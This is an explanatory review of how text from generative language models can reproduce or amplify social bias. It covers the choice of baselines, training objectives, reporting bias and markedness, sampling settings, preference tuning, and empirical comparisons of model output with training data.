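# How text from generative models can perpetuate discrimination when it is read as objective truth

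## What does the warning say, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

A generative model is a computer program that learns patterns from a large collection of examples and produces new examples of the same kind, such as pictures, music or text. Chatbots and writing assistants run on language models, which are generative models for text. The examples these models learn from come from people, often through the internet, and contain people's prejudices. Researchers have worried for years that generated material will pass on those prejudices.

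Campbell, Benton and colleagues (2022) wrote in *A Continuous Time Framework for Discrete Denoising Models* that generative models produce samples (individual outputs) that "accurately reflect the statistics of their training dataset". They warned that these samples can "perpetuate discrimination against minority groups" if people interpret them as "an objective truth" without fully considering the biases in the original data.

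The warning appears in the paper's last appendix, and nothing in the paper tests it. Campbell and colleagues trained their models on 50,000 small pictures of objects and 6,000 short melodies. They acknowledge that these data are less sensitive, and they expect problems when someone applies the same methods to images of people or text from the internet. The closest the paper comes to evidence is a theorem that bounds the error between the distribution of the samples and the distribution of the data, but the theorem does not address how people read the text.

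Two years later, *Diffusion of Thought* (Ye, Gong and colleagues, 2024) repeated the warning almost word for word in an appendix. Its models did produce text, and some were first trained on a large collection of web pages. But its experiments covered multiplication, true-or-false logic and school mathematics, not social groups, so the evidence for or against the warning has to come from other work. Passages like these are fairly common in the field. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, shifted the field's norms by establishing a "Broader Impacts" section for papers, according to *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023).

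Parts of the idea are older. *FairGAN* (2018) pointed out that synthetic records that closely resemble discriminatory real records can also be discriminatory, as can an analysis based on them. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) listed stereotypes and unfair discrimination as a risk that researchers had already observed, citing a model that completed a line about two Muslims with a shooting. Campbell and colleagues add the role of the reader, who takes the output for truth.

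### Four claims in two sentences

The warning breaks into claims that researchers can test separately:

1. Samples accurately reflect the training data.
2. The training data are biased.
3. Readers take the samples for objective truth.
4. Minority groups suffer discrimination as a result.

Campbell and colleagues assert the accuracy of samples without qualification, but they present the reader's trust as a condition ("if") and the harm as a possibility ("can"). One documented case of harm would be enough to make their warning literally true, so it is more useful to ask how often each claim holds and how much harm follows when it does.

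If these claims are wrong, the danger could be greater or smaller than the warning implies. Some models may exaggerate the patterns in their training data, which researchers call bias amplification. Their text then reflects the data inaccurately, and the danger is greater. A model trained to avoid stereotypes also reflects its data inaccurately, but the danger may shrink. Generated text could still do harm if readers distrusted everything a chatbot produced. For example, a company can feed the text into software that ranks job applicants, even if nobody involved believes it.

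"Perpetuate" implies that generated text sustains some discrimination that would otherwise have weakened. To show this, a researcher has to compare generated text with what people would have read instead, such as newspapers and social media posts, which also contain stereotypes.

The term "minority groups", however, is narrower than the research. Much of the evidence concerns women, who are not a numerical minority. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023), uses the broader term "social group" for any part of the population that shares an identity trait, such as age, disability, race, religion or sex.

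### From training text to sample

A language model learns from a collection of text called the training set, which contains hundreds of millions to trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words). Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model assigns high probability to similar text.

A prompt is the text a user supplies, for instance "The nurse picked up". A sample is one text drawn from the model's probabilities, given that prompt. If the model gives "her" a 70% probability of being the next word and "his" 30%, about seven samples in ten will continue with "her", and two people who type the same prompt may get different sentences. One sample reveals little about a model, so researchers who want to measure bias draw hundreds or thousands and count the results.

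The familiar kind of language model generates text from left to right. It computes probabilities for the next token, a program draws one and appends it, and the cycle repeats. Campbell and colleagues studied a different design, called denoising. During training, a program gradually corrupts each example, for instance by replacing pieces of it at random, and the model learns to undo the corruption. To generate something new, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly uses the model to remove it. With text, the noise is often a row of blanks. At each step, the model predicts words for all the blanks at once, and the program fills in a few of them, in any order, until the text is complete.

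This difference matters for the claim that samples are accurate. A left-to-right model samples exactly from its own probabilities when its temperature setting is 1. Lower settings make likely words likelier and rare words rarer. A denoising model's output can differ from its own probabilities, as Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Gets Unmasked?* They prompted LLaDA, a denoising language model, to write stories about people in 60 occupations. For a story about a manager, the model's own probabilities gave a 66% chance of a female main character, but 21% of the manager stories it generated had one.

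Two things go wrong in the procedure. LLaDA's default program draws a word for every blank and keeps the draws with the highest probability, so it tends to discard unlikely words even when chance has picked them. Che and colleagues calculate that an option with a 40% probability therefore appears only about 22% of the time. This rule alone would favour whichever gender the model rates as likelier, which for the manager should have meant more women. The reversal presumably comes from the order in which the program fills the blanks. It starts where the model is most confident, and those early words tend to suggest a man before any pronoun appears. So a sample can misrepresent the model that produced it, whether or not the model represents its training data.

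### Bias and harm

Social bias is a systematic difference in how a model portrays or treats social groups. Gallegos and colleagues count such a difference as social bias only if it arises from historical and structural inequalities of power. They acknowledge that the term is subjective and normative, so measurement alone cannot determine what counts as social bias.

Representational harm is harm done by how a group is portrayed. One example in their survey is a chatbot that replies "I'm sorry to hear that" to a user who mentions being an autistic dad. Allocative harm occurs when people lose out on a job, a loan, medical care or another good because of their group. For example, an employer might screen résumés with a language model that gives lower scores to applicants from one group.

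Papers disagree about how closely representational and allocational bias are connected. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls allocational bias "a direct consequence of representational bias". That seems too strong, because a demeaning sentence may never reach anyone who is hiring, and a screening tool can disadvantage a group through proxies such as a postcode without portraying anyone. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) is more careful, saying that bad portrayals often come before unfair allocation and can also do harm in their own right. It adds that researchers rarely measure the real-world disparities that generated text causes, which is unfortunate because those disparities are a large part of what the warning is about.

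Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, object that the literature uses "harm" both for what a system produces and for what happens in the world afterwards. They borrow a distinction from the philosophy of language between a speech act and its effects. "Can you pass the salt?" is a request, and someone passing the salt is an effect of it. In the same way, a stereotyping sentence such as "Gay men are not very masculine" is an act, and the harm is its effect of further cementing a harmful social hierarchy.

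Corvi and colleagues hold that this cementing happens when the text is generated, whereas people's beliefs may change then or later. If they are right, the harm does not depend on readers mistaking the text for truth, and the "if" in the warning is unnecessary. But it is hard to see how a sentence that nobody reads or uses could cement anything. At least for harms that occur through people's beliefs or decisions, how readers respond is still an open empirical question.

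### Biased compared with what?

Calling a generated sentence biased means comparing it with something. Three comparisons are possible, and the same text can count as biased under one but not another.

One is the training text. Suppose that 80% of the gendered sentences about nurses in the training set use "she". A model that produces "she" 80% of the time is then unbiased, and one that produces it 95% of the time is biased. Gallegos and colleagues call this criterion "replicated distributions" and write it as

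P_output(*w* | *G*) = P_data(*w* | *G*),

meaning that a neutral word *w* should be as probable in generated text about group *G* as it is in some reference collection of text.

Another possible benchmark is the population. This means comparing how often a model writes "she" about nurses with the share of actual nurses who are women, rather than with how often people write "she" about nurses. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) takes this approach, using census data and national surveys of Americans' politics, religion and income.

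The remaining candidate is a view of how people ought to be treated. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025), an audit of the jobs that models recommend to people, compares the recommendations with perfect equality, meaning a uniform distribution. No survey could show that standard to be wrong, because it is not a description of how things are.

The phrase "biased data" can mean that the data misrepresent the population or that the population falls short of a moral standard, so the second problem is easy to miss. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, distinguish the two using crime records. Where the police target a minority, arrests are a poor measure of crime, and they call this mismatch between the data and the world statistical bias. A perfect measure of crime would remove the statistical bias, but the figures would still reflect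 an unjust society, including its decisions about what to define as a crime. They call this societal bias. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) points out that saying what the world should look like takes a philosophical argument.

In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked each of six current models 30 times to invent a chief executive in the United States. Depending on the model, between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. That is too many whether the standard is the share of women among actual American chief executives (33.0%), their share among residents (49.8%) or an equal split (50%). If a model produced 40% women, the choice of standard would matter, because that is too many compared with actual chief executives but too few by the other two standards. The figures don't include the share of women among chief executives in the training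 text, so they cannot show whether the models copied it. No single invented executive is an error, because an invented person has no true gender.

Zheng and colleagues reject the makeup of the workforce as the default baseline because barriers to entry, personnel practices and discrimination helped to produce it. Someone simulating a workforce may use it, in their view, but has to say so. They prefer the resident population, with each person weighted equally, to equal shares for each category. Equal shares, they argue, give a member of a small group more weight than a member of a large one, and the result changes whenever someone splits a category in two. They acknowledge that their choice also rests on premises that others may reject.

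The choice of target affects the scores. A larger test of 51,840 generated texts measured the distance between output and target on a scale from 0 to 1, for race, religion and sexual orientation. Replacing population shares with equal shares as the target changed the individual scores for the same texts by about 0.28 to 0.36 on average. Some scores rose and others fell, so the models' overall scores fell by much less, 0.04 to 0.07.

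Many studies don't specify whether a model's output should match the world as it is or the world as it should be. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that more than half left this open. A typical test compares how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as" and counts any difference as bias. Wang and colleagues trace part of the confusion to the word "discriminate", which can mean to tell groups apart or to treat them unjustly. Their example of a system getting this wrong is Google's Gemini, which falsified history by generating pictures of racially diverse Nazis. Diversity may still be a good aim for pictures of doctors.

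Campbell and colleagues use all three standards within two sentences. "Accurately reflect" compares samples with the training text, and by that standard a perfectly faithful model has no bias. The "biases" in the original data must then be departures from the population or from fair treatment, but Campbell and colleagues do not specify which. A reader who takes a sample for objective truth assumes that it matches the world, while "discrimination" in their sense is a moral charge. The kind of bias in the data matters in practice. If web text misdescribes a group, a trusting reader ends up with a false belief, and more accurate text would help. More accurate text would not help if the web text correctly records an unequal society, because a model can reproduce the inequality accurately and reinforce it by doing so, as *Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020) observes of algorithms in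 general.

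## How do patterns in training text become generated sentences?

A language model can learn to associate engineers with men from its training text, without anyone programming it to. Later steps can strengthen, weaken or reverse that association before anyone reads a generated sentence. Suppose, as an invented example, that "the engineer said that" occurs 1,000 times in a training set, followed by "he" 700 times and by "she" 300 times.

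### Why training copies frequencies

A left-to-right model builds the probability of a whole text out of the probabilities of its tokens. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, write this as

P(*y*₁, …, *y*_N | *x*) = ∏ P(*y*_t | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*_{t−1}),

where *x* is the prompt, *y*_t is the token at position *t*, and the product runs over all N positions. During training, a program goes through real text and checks how much probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. It then adjusts the model to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

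L(θ) = −E_data[log P_θ(*w* | *c*)].

Here θ stands for the model's internal numbers, *c* for the text so far, *w* for the next token, and E_data for the average over the training text. The loss is small when the model gives high probability to what people wrote.

In the engineer example, a model that gives "he" a probability of *q* has a loss of −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*). The loss is 0.69 if the model treats the two words equally (*q* = 0.5) and 0.76 if it exaggerates the pattern (*q* = 0.9). The minimum, 0.61, is at *q* = 0.7, the frequency of "he" in the text. Training therefore pushes the model away from both exaggeration and equal treatment.

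The same holds for any text, because the loss splits into two parts:

L(θ) = H(P_data) + D(P_data ‖ P_θ).

The first part, the entropy of the text, measures how unpredictable the text is and does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(P_data / P_θ) over the training text. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. Minimising the loss therefore means minimising the divergence, and after any given passage, an ideal model would assign each possible next word the same probability as it has in the data. *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2025) bases an argument on this fact, discussed at the end of this section.

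Real models fall short of the ideal because most long passages occur only once. With no frequency to copy, a model has to generalise from similar passages. Resnik gives the example of *Les Misérables* and the battle of Thermopylae, which rarely appear together but which a model can connect because both appear near the word "outnumbered". In the same way, a model could presumably link a group to a trait even if no sentence in its training text does. Researchers have to measure whether real models copy the data or exaggerate them.

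The exact probability that a denoising model assigns to a text is hard to compute, so Campbell and colleagues minimise an upper bound on the average negative log-probability of the data. Lowering this bound limits how badly the model can fit the data. A model that had learned to undo the corruption perfectly would produce samples with the same frequencies as the training data.

### Why the frequencies are not facts about the world

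The 70% in the example counts sentences about engineers. It doesn't count engineers, and there are several reasons why the two can differ.

One pattern in training text is reporting bias, the gap between how often people write about something and how often it occurs. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) looked for it in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" 0.7 million and "hugged" 0.6 million. "Was late" appeared about 15 times as often as "was on time". According to the figures used in the paper, the United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, yet plane crashes came up more than twice as often in the web text.

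Gordon and Van Durme explain the pattern partly with a principle from the philosopher Paul Grice, that speakers should be as informative as necessary and no more. For example, people mention that a man has one leg, but not that he has two. People also write about what they find interesting or important, whether or not it is common, and what they over-report varies by genre.

More text does not fix this, because people's writing habits stay the same. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), Kamath, Hessel and colleagues studied models that combine pictures and text. They estimated that only 0.1% of the captions in one collection of about two billion described where things were relative to each other. Training on more data, using larger models and adding other languages did not produce the missing skills, but captions written to careful instructions helped.

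"Green banana" is a more common phrase than "yellow banana", as Kamath and colleagues note, but Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, found signs that very large text-only models can overcome this kind of distortion when asked for an object's typical colour. Text contains indirect clues to what people leave out. For example, "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two. But even if a model answers a direct question correctly, ordinary writing is still skewed, and the training objective still favours reproducing that skew in a story.

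When people write about social groups, they often leave out the expected by treating a dominant group as the default and naming other groups explicitly, a tendency called *markedness*. *Marked Personas* (2023) cites earlier observations that American texts typically refer to white people without mentioning race but often label people who are not white. Suppose a newspaper mentions a suspect's ethnicity only when the suspect belongs to a minority. Every ethnicity mentioned in its crime reports will then be a minority one, even if most suspects are from the majority. A model trained on these reports would learn a much stronger link between minorities and crime than the one in police records, even if every report were true.

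Markedness can also make word counts misleading. Writers may specify "male nurse" because they expect readers to picture a woman, so the phrase could be common where male nurses are rare. A model may keep a default assumption even when a prompt contradicts it. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) describes stories that a model continued from the words "the nurse and his partner". Most treated the nurse as a man, but some introduced a male main character and made the nurse a woman he knew.

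Web text also overrepresents some writers. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) examined the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites with English text, taken from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for training. Organisations ran three-quarters of the sites, and the individuals who had sites worked mostly in creative fields and media. Most sites with an identifiable location were based in the United States or the United Kingdom. The study did not examine race or gender, which people seldom state on such pages.

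Developers then filter what they collect. Lucy and colleagues applied ten published filters to pages from these sites. One set of rules, used for the language model Gopher, removed 42% of pages from jewellery designers' sites and 16% from counsellors'. It also removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe. Filters that compare pages with Wikipedia or other reference texts also kept pages on some topics more often than others. So a training set doesn't accurately reflect even what people write online.

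The differences between languages and regions are far larger. Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026), in *FineWeb-CLaR*, tried to assign a region to each of the 30.9 billion documents in two open collections of web text. They counted 1.33 billion documents in British English and 546 in the Chichewa of Malawi. In about a third of the 5,954 language-region combinations they analysed for topics, a single web domain supplied more than half of the documents. These figures are rough because the labels come from web addresses, which don't reveal where an author lives, and three-quarters of the documents got no label. Even so, what a model learns about a small community may depend on what one website published.

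### From probabilities to a sentence

Suppose a model has learned the engineer example perfectly. The program that draws the next word can still change the proportions. It usually applies a temperature *T*, which turns each probability *p* into

*p*^(1/*T*) / Σ *p*^(1/*T*),

where the sum covers all the possible next words. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, the program squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. The squares of 0.7 and 0.3 are 0.49 and 0.09, and 0.49 is about 84% of their total.

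| Setting | "he" | "she" |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 70% | 30% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 77% | 23% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| Always the likeliest word | 100% | 0% |

The model is the same in every row. With the last setting, a user would get a male engineer every time, even from a model that had copied its training text without error. The rest of the story usually keeps the pronoun the program drew first, so the effect extends beyond one word.

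Many programs remove unlikely words before choosing the next one. Nucleus sampling, or top-p sampling, ranks the possible next words by probability and keeps the most likely ones until their total reaches a threshold. Suppose the options after "the engineer said that" are "he" at 70%, "she" at 22% and "they" at 8% (invented figures). With a threshold of 0.9, the program keeps "he" and "she", which total 92%, and drops "they". It then rescales the remaining probabilities to about 76% and 24%. "They" will never appear in that position, however many times the program runs, even though it followed the phrase in about 8% of cases in the training text.

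Yang and colleagues describe a threshold of 0.9 with a temperature of 1 as a mild setting, but its effect on a small group depends on wording. The rule removes tokens, so if writers refer to a group in many ways, it may remove some of those references and keep others.

Raising the temperature above 1 makes rare words more frequent, including words that don't fit. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) set it to 1.4, and one short story about a doctor degenerated into fragments of computer code.

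### What preference tuning changes

So far, the example has involved a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Companies rarely offer one to the public as a chatbot. They usually first train it further on examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Then, in preference tuning, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Two common methods of preference tuning are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO).

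Both methods favour answers that raters like, but they include a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before. Slocum and colleagues worked out the result for a choice between two answers. If a share *p* of raters prefers answer *y*, the best possible model under these methods satisfies

π(*y*) ∝ π_ref(*y*) · *p*^(1/β),

where π_ref is the distribution before tuning, π is the distribution after it and β is the strength of the penalty. Developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' preferences to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power. If two answers were equally probable before tuning and 80% of raters prefer one of them, a β of 0.1 makes that answer 99.9999% probable. The 20% who disagreed have almost no influence on what the model writes.

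Under this formula, a slight preference among raters can strengthen or reverse the stereotype about the engineer. Suppose β is 0.1 and raters compare two answers that differ only in the pronoun. If 55% of them prefer "he", the probability of "he" rises from 70% to about 95%. If 55% prefer "she", it falls to about 24%.

Real training may stop short of these values, but the narrowing is easy to observe. Slocum and colleagues asked a model tuned with DPO for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. It frequently gave the doctor the same name, gender and relationship to the patient. Yang and colleagues found that tuning reduced the effective number of plausible next tokens by a factor of two to five overall. At the start of an answer, the number could fall from 12 to 1.2. Temperature and nucleus sampling therefore have less effect on a tuned model, since few alternatives are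 left to suppress.

Most of the narrowing seems to happen during preference tuning. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports research by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and direct preference optimization (DPO), a preference-tuning method, reduced it. After tuning, between 40% and 79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA test got sampled answers that all meant the same thing. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can increase or reduce diversity, depending on the model and the data. It also suggests that preference tuning narrows output because raters tend to favour answers that were already likely under the base model, even when the alternatives are equally correct. If so, unusual portrayals of people are at a disadvantage even when raters have no prejudice against the group portrayed.

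Yang and colleagues suspect that tuning mostly steers a model towards continuations that the base model could already produce. When they started a base model's answer with a few words in the style of a tuned model, its range of continuations shrank much as it does after tuning. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) likewise found that preference tuning stayed within the range of outputs that supervised fine-tuning had selected.

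The best evidence on how tuning affects stereotypes comes from Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*. They had four published versions of OLMo 3, each from a different stage of training, write a total of 9,600 stories about workers in 15 occupations, without specifying anyone's gender. They then used a second model to determine which gender each story implied. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning as in the base model, 2.77 times as high after DPO and 3.14 times as high after a last stage of training on tasks with checkable answers. In all but the most male-dominated occupations, the models' stories had a higher share of women than the American workforce does.

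The base model's occupational stereotypes nevertheless persisted. If the odds of a character being a woman rose by a factor of 3.14 in every occupation, an occupation with 10% women in the base model's stories would go to 26%, and one with 80% would go to 93%. Women would become more common in both, but the stories would still portray the second as women's work.

An older comparison, *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), fits this pattern. It found male main characters in 82% of stories by GPT-2 XL, which predates intensive tuning. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini favoured women, but still ranked occupations by gender in a way that resembled human stereotypes. These models differ in much more than tuning, so Gadhia and colleagues' comparison of stages is more convincing. Similarly, *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that instruction tuning generally made models' answers more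 expert but left the order of demographic groups largely unchanged.

The source of the extra women is unclear. Gadhia and colleagues searched the supervised fine-tuning data and found only 7.7% more female words than male ones. Most of the 15 occupations were predominantly male in the passages that mentioned them. So the model did not simply copy the proportions in its latest training data, at least. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* suggests that developers may have tried to correct a bias and overshot, but nobody has shown this for OLMo 3.

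### Is harmful bias inevitable?

Resnik argues that harmful bias follows from what a language model is. A good language model, by definition, closely approximates human text, so it has to capture much of what shapes that text, including people's prejudices as well as their grammar and knowledge. It cannot separate what is harmful from the rest, because its training objective measures only how probable words are.

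Resnik illustrates this with three statements about nurses that are statistically true in the United States: a nurse is a healthcare worker, is likely to wear blue at work, and is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of what "nurse" means. The other two could have been otherwise. Nobody minds if someone uses blue clothing at work to recognise a nurse, but guessing at a party that a woman in a dress is a nurse would be offensive, even if the odds supported the guess. In a training set, all three are just patterns in which words occur together.

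Resnik thinks tuning cannot solve the problem. It replaces the biases of a huge number of writers with those of a much smaller number of raters, who follow a company's instructions. Norms also change after the raters have finished. The penalty for moving away from the earlier model further limits how much bias tuning can remove, but without it the model might produce gibberish that scores well. Resnik compares the effort to squeezing a balloon, which bulges somewhere else. He proposes models that represent the stable meaning of a word separately from what people merely associate with it.

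Stephen Downes, commenting on the paper on a personal website, questions whether models have no way to tell definitions from statistical generalisations. Training text does contain clues to the difference. People write that a nurse who is a man is still a nurse, and they complain when someone assumes that a nurse must be a woman. Resnik acknowledges there is no proof that models fail to pick up the distinction, but puts the burden of proof on those who think models do pick it up. Resnik also accepts that a model can describe the distinction when asked, but doubts that this affects its other behaviour.

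A better reply is that the argument describes the base model, while most people use tuned ones. Tuning on human preferences adds information that word frequencies lack, about which true generalisations people object to. The penalty also does not preserve any particular stereotype. In Slocum and colleagues' formula, a 55% majority of raters was enough to reduce a 70% pattern to 24%. Tuned models also depart from human patterns in practice. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that they remained more benevolent than a human baseline under all three ways of framing the prompt, and that they could not fully play malicious characters when instructed to.

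This reply shows that a model need not reproduce every prejudice in its training text, but not that tuning removes harmful bias in general. Raters can correct only what they notice, and someone comparing two stories about one engineer can't see a ranking of occupations. Such rankings persist in OLMo 3, as Resnik would predict, although fidelity to human text doesn't explain the large number of female characters. Resnik also stresses that tuning can stop a bias from appearing in answers to direct questions while leaving it intact in answers to indirect ones. Calling bias "inevitable" is therefore too strong, but it is the default, and developers have to find each harmful pattern before they can train against it.

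## Do samples copy their training data or exaggerate it?

To test whether samples "accurately reflect" their training data, researchers must measure the same pattern in both. Few can do this for text, because companies keep most training sets secret. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, note that nearly all the research they review came from outside the major AI companies, without access to training data. Existing comparisons mostly cover small open models, especially the OLMo family, whose developer also publishes the training text.

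### How to measure exaggeration

Zhao and co-authors proposed the usual measure of bias amplification in 2017, for programs that label pictures. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, write it for a single occupation as

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|,

where T is the percentage of women among people with that occupation in the training data, and G is the percentage in the generated output. Each term is a distance from an even split, so A is positive if the output is more lopsided than the data. Averaging A over many occupations gives a score for the model.

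Suppose women make up 30% of the engineers in the training text but only 16% of those in the samples. Then A = |16 − 50| − |30 − 50| = 34 − 20 = 14, so the samples exaggerate the gender imbalance in the training text by 14 percentage points. But if 16% of real engineers are women, the samples match the workforce and the training text overstates the share of women.

The formula would also give a score of 14 to samples with 84% women, although they reverse the pattern instead of exaggerating it. Seshadri and colleagues leave out occupations where this happens. The score is also low when a small group disappears. If a minority makes up 1% of the characters in the training text and none of those in the samples, the score is only one point.

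Wang and Russakovsky's directional measure (2021) compares the data with chance instead of an even split. For each pair of a group and an occupation, it takes the change in the group's share,

Δ = P_samples(group | occupation) − P_data(group | occupation).

A rise counts as amplification if the group and the occupation occur together in the data more often than chance would predict, and a fall counts if they occur together less often. The score is the average over all pairs.

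In the engineer example, Δ is −14 points. If women are 45% of all the workers in the training text, they are underrepresented among its engineers, and the fall counts as 14 points of amplification, as before. But if women are only 20% of the workers, they are overrepresented among the engineers, so the same fall weakens the link between women and engineering, and the score is −14. Whether a model counts as exaggerating can therefore depend on the choice of measure, especially with web text, where men outnumber women.

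A second version of the measure swaps the two conditions to show how often a woman in the output is an engineer. A prompt like "The engineer said that" tests how a model assigns gender to a job, and "The woman worked as" tests how it assigns jobs to a gender. A model could exaggerate the pattern in its training data on one of these tests and copy it on the other.

### Comparisons of text with its training data

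*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the most recent comparison, followed the open models OLMo 2 and Pythia through their training. It used two standard tests made of paired sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". The bias score is the share of pairs for which a model favours the stereotype, so 50% means no overall preference.

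Yahia and colleagues then looked for the same words in portions of each model's training text. They measured the link between two words *a* and *b* by their pointwise mutual information,

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))],

which is positive if the words occur together more often than chance would predict. The more strongly the training text favoured the stereotypical wording over the alternative, the more the model tended to favour it too. This correlation was absent before training and significant from step 2,000 onwards, even after controls for word frequency and sentence length. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes grew fastest in the first 7% of the main training run, while the model was also learning to predict ordinary language. Later tuning largely preserved the correlation.

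So the models very probably pick up stereotypes from the way words occur together in their training text. But the correlation can't show whether they copy those stereotypes or exaggerate them, because a model that doubled every skew in its training text would still rank the stereotypes in the same order, and the correlation would be just as high. Yahia and colleagues also measured the probabilities that models assign to prewritten sentences, not what the models write when they generate text freely.

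Experiments that change the training data provide more direct evidence of cause. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) reports that models further trained on tweets by American partisans acquired the biases in those tweets. Changes to the main training text have less predictable effects. Yahia and colleagues compared models whose training sets differed in a single source. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two tests.

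Models trained on identical data can still have different biases. Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models that differed only in their random seeds, which determine the random parts of training, such as a model's starting values. On one of the tests, the models' overall bias scores differed by up to 4 percentage points, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19. If the test measures those stereotypes fairly, at least one of the models must have reflected its data on physical appearance rather badly.

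*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) provides the most useful measurement of exaggeration in generated text. It examines an earlier model, OLMo 7B, and the roughly three trillion tokens of its training text, Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, the researchers retrieved a sample of 100,000 documents and counted gendered words in the sentences that named the occupation. They then prompted the base model and two tuned versions with 23 phrasings per occupation, such as "On a typical day, the engineer ...", and collected over three million responses.

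Their score is the average distance from an even split between men and women. Zhao and co-authors' measure is roughly a model's score minus the score for the training text.

| Distance from an even split, in percentage points | Training text | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations | 25 | 35 | 21 | 25 |
| Construction and extraction | 37 | 43 | 28 | 23 |
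| Protective service | 29 | 38 | 19 | 0 |
| Personal care and service | 8 | 2 | 24 | 27 |
| Healthcare support | 1 | 2 | 25 | 37 |

The base model exaggerated the imbalance by 10 points. Lowering the temperature or removing unlikely words can cause this (see the previous section), but here it also happened at a temperature of 1 with no words removed, so something else must have contributed.

Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones in the training text, and the base model shifted further towards men. The imbalance grew in construction and protective service, which the training text links with men, but shrank in personal care and service, which it links with women. This looks more like a general tendency to write about men than an exaggeration of every stereotype.

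A model can match its training data on average and still differ from it in nearly every part. The version with preference tuning had the same overall score as the training text, but it overrepresented women in most occupations. Its protective service workers were evenly split between the sexes, while healthcare support moved from almost even to 37 points away.

Thaler and colleagues also found a possible source of the extra women. In the preference-tuning data, the answers raters preferred had an average gender imbalance of 12.8% towards men, compared with 20.4% for the rejected answers. Preference tuning rewards the difference between the two sets, so it could still have pushed the model towards women. Something similar might help explain the surplus of women that Gadhia and colleagues found in OLMo 3, which the proportions in the fine-tuning text could not account for.

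The 10-point figure compares two different measures. Thaler and colleagues counted gendered words in the training text but whole responses in the samples, and they discarded any response with both male and female words. This makes a model that copies its data look like one that exaggerates. If every response had two gendered words, each independently male 70% of the time, 49% of responses would be all male and 9% all female. Discarding the rest would leave 84% male among those that remain. The real distortion is presumably much smaller, because the gendered words in a short response usually refer to one person.

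Researchers have compared the output of language models with the training data since at least 2019, when *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models* (Bordia and Bowman) measured gender bias in three collections of text and in the output of models trained on them. Anyone who trains a small model can make this comparison because they have its data, but nobody outside the companies can make it for the models that most people use.

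### Are the prompts like the training data?

Because of markedness, people who write about a female mechanic often mention her gender, but prompts in tests of gender bias leave gender out on purpose. Seshadri and colleagues suspected that this difference could make a model seem to exaggerate its training data when it does not. They tested this on Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose training pictures have public captions.

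When prompts for pictures of engineers did not mention gender, women appeared in 10% of the generated pictures. This matched their share of the training pictures of engineers whose captions did not mention gender. Women appeared in 25% of all the training pictures of engineers because those with captions that mentioned gender showed women more often. Comparing the generated pictures with the full set therefore makes the model appear to exaggerate the imbalance. Captions for pictures of mechanics followed a similar pattern, mentioning gender for 68% of the pictures of women and 30% of the pictures of men.

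Across 62 occupations, the apparent amplification was 12.6 points. It fell to 8.7 when Seshadri and colleagues used only captions without gender words, and to 4.4 when they also chose captions that resembled the prompts. When they used the training captions themselves as prompts, it was 0.7. That last figure understates the amplification, since many of the captions tell the model whether to show a man or a woman. For captions that don't mention gender, the figure was 2.1. So most of the apparent amplification, though probably not all of it, came from comparing prompts with training captions that were unlike them.

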